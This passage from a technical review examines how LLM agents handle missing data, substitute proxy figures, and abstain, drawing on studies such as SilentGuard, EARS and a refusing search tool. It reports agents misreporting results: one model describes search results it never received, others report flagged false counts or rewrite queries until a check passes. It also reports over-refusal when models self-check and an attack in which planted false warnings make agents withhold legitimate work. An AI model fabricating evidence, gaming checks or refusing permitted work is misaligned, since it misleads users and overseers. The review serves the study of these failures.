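if problems is empty:
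    calculate and report the requested quantity
else if a proxy is available, useful and safe to give:
    report it under its own name and list the problems
else:
    say that the figure cannot be determined
```

For the electricity question, step 1 lists two required quantities, household sales and the number of households, both for the town last year. The tools return 600 GWh of electricity sales. The entity, concept and period match, and the unit can be converted, but the scope is "all customers" and the record requires "households". The agent can report that total sales were 600 GWh and that it found no figure for household sales, but it must not call 7,500 kWh the household average.

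A model that has already seen the 600 GWh figure may describe the request in words that fit it, such as "electricity sales per household", and then find that everything matches. Writing the record before the model sees the figure helps prevent this, especially if a separate model call writes the record from the question alone. That call can still misread the question, and the harness would then enforce the wrong record.

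When an answer is calculated, the comparison has to be made for every input. The final 7,500 kWh has the right unit and could be labelled correctly, but the wrong scope appears only on the sales figure used to calculate it. Zhu and colleagues also check every input when they apply their value, binding and support verdicts to a calculated number.

### Missing metadata, synonyms and false alarms

Most of the difficulty is in two functions that the pseudocode does not spell out, the one that reads the metadata and the one that decides whether two descriptions are equivalent.

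A tool may return only "sales: 600", without indicating which customers the figure covers. If the harness treats an unknown scope as a match, the agent can still report a proxy as the requested figure. If it treats every unknown scope as a mismatch, the agent will decline to answer many questions it could have answered. For low-stakes questions, the agent can reasonably report the number and note that its scope is unknown.

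Filling in the missing parts can take a lot of work. Zhu and colleagues had to write their own rules for much of the benchmark material that didn't come from tagged financial statements. Of the 216 rules that affect their reference answers, 22 follow an outside authority and 194 are design choices. Other reasonable choices would have changed some of the answers.

The harness also has to read the parts from the result, not copy them from the request. If the agent asks for household sales and the service ignores the filter, a copied scope of "households" will match the request even though the figure covers all sales. When the fault isn't visible in the response, Dip and colleagues detect it by sending extra queries whose counts must add up. The metadata also needs to include whether the result is complete, because a total of the first 20 rows of a truncated result has the wrong scope even if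 each row is labelled correctly.

A comparison of exact words would reject "residential customers" when the record calls for "households", although an electricity company may mean nearly the same thing by both. A looser comparison can accept terms that differ in meaning. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues replaced their word overlap with a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the checker's recall fell from 54 to 21 per cent at roughly the same precision. They explain that the labels in result files depend on exact terms, which a general measure of meaning handles poorly. "Debt due within one year" and "long-term debt due within one year" also score as similar on such a measure, but the difference between them made the ExxonMobil answer wrong.

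A list of approved equivalents for each field is safer. An expert could record that "turnover" means "revenue" in British accounts and that "sales" sometimes does not. The harness can then treat any pair missing from the list as unknown, which leads to a caveat or a question to the user.

Even a fairly accurate check can produce many false alarms when proxies are uncommon. Suppose one answer in ten is an undisclosed proxy, and the check flags 90 per cent of the proxies and 10 per cent of the good answers. Among 1,000 answers, it will flag 90 of the 100 proxies and 90 of the 900 good answers, so half of its flags will be wrong. Halving the false flags would lower that share more than catching the remaining ten proxies would. If the agent abstains on every flag, it loses a tenth of its good answers.

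The response to a flag should therefore depend on how certain the mismatch is. A direct conflict between "households" and "all customers" in reliable metadata is a good reason not to give the figure as the answer. An unfamiliar synonym justifies only a warning or a second look. Dip and colleagues' system withholds a value when the value fails a check that a correct service always passes, but only warns when the failed check was learned from examples. The Monitor allows one revision, which serves the same purpose because an agent can keep a sound answer by pointing to evidence the check missed.

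## What makes an agent abstain once the gap is known

Agents often report a figure even after being warned that it is wrong. In one experiment by Dip and colleagues, a judge model given the results of a consistency check flagged 82.4 per cent of the runs in which an API had returned a false count. The agents saw the judge's verdict but still reported the count in 77.4 per cent of the flagged runs.

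Researchers have tried four ways to make an agent abstain once the gap is known. The tool can refuse to return a result, the harness can attach a warning to the result, or the prompt can permit the agent to say that the figure cannot be determined. The harness can also withhold the value, which is the only method of the four that takes the decision away from the model.

### A search tool that refuses

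Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, changed a search tool so that it could refuse instead of returning the nearest passages. They tested agents on 557 questions with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent answered every question once with the full index and once after the researchers removed the supporting articles and any other passage that contained the answer, so that a correct answer could come only from the model's memory. The agents could search up to eight times, and nobody told them that the tool might refuse.

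The table shows the percentage of questions on which each agent abstained when the supporting passages were missing, averaged over two sets of questions, for six of the seven agents. In the third column, the system prompt told the agent to answer "unknown" if it found no evidence. In the fourth, the tool reported that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information. In the last, the tool also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown".

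| Agent | Ordinary search | Instruction in the prompt | Refusal with a reason | Refusal with a reason and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 19 | 94 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | not tested | 1 | 5 |

A refusal with a reason raised abstention from 23 to 97 per cent for the two Qwen models together and from 28 to 57 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across these three agents, wrong answers fell from 64.5 to 10.5 per cent. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, abstention rose only from 7 to 14 per cent.

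Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. After a refusal, they were right on 39 per cent of the questions and wrong on 43 per cent. The instruction in the prompt had more effect, but they still answered about two questions in three. Their memory would probably be less accurate for a figure like Harlow's German research spending, which is more obscure than most facts in Wikipedia. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers left out questions whose answer was a number or a year.

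Search-R1 is a small model trained to search, with a reward for matching the correct answer and none for "unknown". After a refusal, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72 per cent of the cases where it then answered wrongly, its reasoning described a search result it had never received. Kalai and colleagues would predict this behaviour from a model that gets no reward for abstaining.

The wording of the refusal also affected abstention. For the two Qwen models and Haiku, abstention averaged 24.4 per cent with ordinary search, 79.4 per cent with an empty list, 79.5 per cent with a bare code meaning "no result", 83.7 per cent with a reason and 92.5 per cent with a reason and advice. A softer version, which returned the usual passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant, raised abstention only to 29.2 per cent, apparently because the agents often failed to disregard the passages.

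### Why real detectors fall short

In these tests the tool refused at the right moments because the researchers knew which passages they had removed. A real tool must infer from its own results that the answer is missing. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors and measured their effect on Qwen3-8B. The table gives percentages of questions, again averaged over the two sets.

| What decides when to refuse | Refused at least once, answer missing | Refused at least once, answer present | Agent abstained, answer missing |
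|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary search) | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Statistics of the search scores | 27 | 6 | 26 |
| A model that scores each passage against the query | 33 | 5 | 31 |
| The same model with a looser threshold | 54 | 10 | 45 |
| A language model that judges whether passages could support an answer | 66 | 31 | 55 |
| Perfect knowledge of each search | 87 | 0 | 75 |
| Perfect knowledge of each question | 100 | 0 | 94 |

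Search scores measure only how well a passage matches the query, so a passage about Harlow's worldwide research spending could score well on a query about Germany. The language-model judge checks whether the passage answers the question, so it detects more gaps, but it also refused on nearly a third of the questions that the index could answer. These refusals lowered Haiku's accuracy on one set of answerable questions from 54 to 45 per cent.

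Even a detector that made no mistakes about individual searches would miss some gaps. In 8 to 24 per cent of searches, depending on the agent and the questions, removing the supporting passages did not change the top results, because the query had not found those passages. The results of such a search therefore can't show whether the answer is in the index.

### Testing whether a count can be right

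Database counts allow a firmer test. Dip and colleagues first surveyed 15 public research APIs to see how often a plausible mistake in a request produces a false result with a success status. Ten of the APIs ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for all records. Three ignored a filter with a typo in its value, and six of the 14 they could test returned fewer records than requested without warning. Eleven of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

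ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned a false count of 2,921,148 records, about 691 times the correct number of 4,225. iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 when the correct number was 11,212, an error that would be much harder to notice.

The researchers' system, SilentGuard, tests a count with extra queries to the same API. For two conditions A and B, the counts must satisfy

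N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose a catalogue holds 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed a quality check and 30 did not. A correct service returns 90 for samples that passed, 30 for those that did not and 120 for all tumour samples, so the first two counts add up to the third. A service that ignores the quality filter returns 120 for all three queries. The first two counts then add up to 240, not 120, so the harness can detect the error without having the correct count.

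SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in the request, so it can detect an ignored filter in any position. The test assumes that the service counts every record as either meeting a condition or failing it. Suppose five of the 30 remaining samples had no recorded quality result, and the service left them out of both groups. It would return 90 and 25, which add up to 115 instead of 120, and the test would reject a correct count of 90. The equation held in all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but the sample is small.

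When a count fails, the harness sends the request again. If the new count fails too, the harness removes it from the response and tells the agent it can try another query or say that the count cannot be determined. The harness then rejects any answer based on an unchecked count. After two rejections, the harness itself answers "cannot be determined", so some abstentions come from the harness rather than the model.

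### Warning, permission and withholding

Dip and colleagues compared these measures on 36 questions about a simulated catalogue of 400 records. The catalogue returned only counts, so an agent could not inspect the records. Seven open models answered the questions under six kinds of fault, each of which recurred on every call. The researchers later added three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of faulted runs that ended in a wrong count.

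| Measure | Mean of seven open models | Range across the seven | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0 | 32 to 87 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warning | 70.1 | 19 to 87 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 | 0 to 59 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Withholding | 1.7 | 0 to 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A warning alone changed little for the open models. After an earlier version of the warning, though, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned the problem. Those that did would have given a user some notice, which the error rate does not reflect.

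Permission to abstain also did little by itself. When a prompt described this kind of fault and allowed the agent to say that the count could not be determined, 73.3 per cent of answers were still wrong, because nothing in the response showed which counts were false. Combining the warning with the permission cut wrong answers to 18.2 per cent, but results varied by model. One model never gave a wrong count, while another still did so in 59 per cent of runs.

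Withholding had a similar effect on every model. The message that accompanies a withheld value also permits abstention, so withholding should be compared with a warning and permission (18.2 per cent), not with a warning alone (70.1 per cent). Taking the decision away from the model still makes a large difference, but it works only with good evidence. When the harness blocked results based on the verdict of a judge that had not seen the consistency check, 70.8 per cent of answers were still wrong. This fell to 6.1 per cent when the same judge had the check's results and the blocking was unchanged.

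Among the GPT-5.6 models, greater capability did not remove the need for a check. Sol had the highest error rate of the three without a guard and the lowest with a warning. When the researchers told the three models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5 per cent, but correct answers on fault-free questions fell from 92.1 to 20.4 per cent. The models seem to have refused nearly everything. Warnings also lowered accuracy on those questions, to 71.8 per cent, whereas it was 98.1 per cent with withholding.

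### Giving the model a way to report failure

Permission is more effective when the tool's response is visibly unusable. In Sethi and colleagues' tests of unusable responses, 14.1 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were dishonest under the standard prompt. The share fell to 0.9 per cent when the model had to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED".

Two other instructions that told the model to verify the result, but gave it no set way to report failure, left 4.5 and 6.5 per cent of answers dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a named alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the status line also makes the model classify the result before it writes anything else, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

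Few developers seem to provide such an alternative. The researchers read the default prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to the prompt of one of them, CrewAI, reduced dishonest answers from 28.3 to 6.1 per cent.

A harness can also read the line and act on it. More than 99 per cent of the answers marked "FAILED" were honest, whereas almost half of the answers that omitted the line contained fabrications. A model that does not detect the gap will still write "OK". The honesty prompt that Kaynar and colleagues tested had the same weakness, since it helped with explicit errors but not with truncated data.

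### The cost in unanswered questions

SilentGuard prevents errors by abstaining, and it rarely recovers the right figure. In the catalogue tests, correct answers under faults fell from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent, because some values that failed the check were right or led the agent to a right answer. Dip and colleagues showed the overall effect by combining results from faulted and fault-free runs in different proportions. If a quarter of calls are faulty, 1,000 questions would turn out roughly as follows.

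| | No guard | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 900 (90%) | 670 (67%) |
| Wrong answers | 220 (24.6% of answers) | 22 (3.3% of answers) |
| Right answers | 680 | 645 |

The user loses about 35 right answers and avoids about 200 wrong ones. This raises the total score if the penalty for an error is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right answer.

Withholding answers is less worthwhile when agents would often have been right despite the fault. In a version of the test that asked for lists of records, with kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues had not designed for, withholding cut wrong lists from 37.8 to 11.5 per cent but also cut correct lists from 56.7 to 7.1 per cent. It is worthwhile there only if a wrong list does nearly twice as much harm as a correct list does good. Because of this trade-off, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*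 (2026) compares methods at equal coverage.

Repairing the count avoids some of this loss. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that recalculated a failed count by another route. It gave the right answer in 57.3 per cent of faulted runs and a wrong one in 3.0 per cent. But on six new kinds of fault, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts on the same tasks, all from faults that its check could not detect.

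An agent can recover by itself if a correct query exists and the harness helps find it. The researchers gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs. Rejecting any filter name that was not on the API's published list, and showing the agent that list, raised correct answers from 3.5 to 70.8 per cent. When the documentation instead gave the wrong format for a date, SilentGuard withheld the count but could not show the agent how to correct the request. Agents then answered correctly only 2.9 per cent of the time and abstained 77.1 per cent of the time. A request for a figure that no tool holds is closer to this second case.

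More abstention can also be harmful. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that false warnings planted in untrusted text can make agents withhold legitimate work, and that prompts urging caution can make this worse.

### Proxies that pass the check

SilentGuard tests whether an API answered the request it received, not whether the agent sent the right request. If a user asks for tumour samples that passed the quality check and the agent requests all tumour samples, the service correctly returns 120. The count passes because these 120 and the 280 other samples add up to the 400 in the catalogue.

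Dip and colleagues found this kind of error in their tests with real APIs. They reran the agents' final queries for 60 wrong answers that SilentGuard had let through, this time with the count test, which would have caught eight. In 14 cases the agent had dropped one of the two conditions, and in 38 it had written a different query whose counts were consistent, for instance by searching for plain words instead of a specific field.

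Withholding a value may push an agent towards a proxy. In the test with the wrong date format, one model responded to a withheld count by filtering on the year instead, which produced three of the seven wrong answers. Another version of the harness accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible. Agents using it often changed the query until a count passed and then reported that count, which accounted for 130 of the version's 266 wrong answers. SilentGuard reduces this by accepting a count only if its query has at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. An agent can still evade this rule by sending the looser query from the start.

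The way these checks work implies that they cannot detect a proxy the agent chooses itself. An API that correctly returns a related quantity satisfies every identity of this kind. For example, Harlow's worldwide research spending of €48 million is a correct response to a request for worldwide spending, and splitting it by year or by department would give parts that add up to the total. Dip and colleagues did not test requests for quantities that an API does not hold, so there is no measured rate for this failure.

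Their results suggest trying a binding check, which could supply the missing evidence by comparing the figure with the user's question. The harness could then use the result to stop the agent from reporting the €48 million as the German figure, while still letting it report the amount as worldwide spending.

### Passing the reason on to the user

In multi-agent systems, the agent that discovers the gap may not be the one that answers the user. A coordinator passes the request to a specialised sub-agent and writes the final answer from the result. If the sub-agent returns only "48 million", the coordinator may be unable to tell that the figure is a proxy.

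Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, describe a remedy from an assistant for online merchants, developed at the e-commerce company Shopify. When a sub-agent cannot fulfil a request, it returns a reason and one of four categories:

- Ambiguous query: the request has several materially different meanings.
- Insufficient input: the meaning is clear, but the sub-agent needs more information.
- Missing capability: the sub-agent does not support what the user wants.
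- Misrouting: another sub-agent should handle the request.

Before this change, the sub-agent sometimes substituted a proxy. For example, a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50, but the system had no filters for gender or age, so the sub-agent searched for those words in the labels merchants attach to customers. The coordinator then told the merchant there were no such customers. With *EARS*, the sub-agent returned "missing capability" and explained that the filters were unavailable. The coordinator passed this on and offered to select customers by purchases or location instead.

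Another merchant wanted customers who might buy shoes wholesale. The sub-agent originally looked for people who had viewed products labelled "wholesale" and found none, which was another false negative. With *EARS*, it asked what would indicate wholesale interest. The coordinator suggested repeat purchases or large orders, and the merchant could then choose the proxy.

Xie and colleagues trained the sub-agents on 13,853 past requests, including 1,086 that called for abstention. Four language models had to agree before a request received an abstention label. Training raised the share of sub-agent outputs that passed an automated check from 68.5 to 78.9 per cent. Describing the four categories in the prompt without training raised it only to 70.5 per cent, so these fairly small models needed training as well as permission to abstain.

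Human experts also rated the whole assistant on 2,000 real requests, and its success rate rose from 71.5 to 84 per cent. The experts agreed with 93 per cent of the sub-agents' abstentions, but the sub-agents abstained on only 70 per cent of the requests where they should have. The study did not compare abstentions with and without an explanation, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

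Nearly all the improvement was in the sub-agent that selects groups of customers, whose share of semantically correct outputs rose from 61.9 to 82.7 per cent. The sub-agent that reports business figures, such as a shop's conversion rate, stayed at about 75 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of its requests appeared to require abstention, so the study offers little evidence of how well the method works when the missing item is a number.
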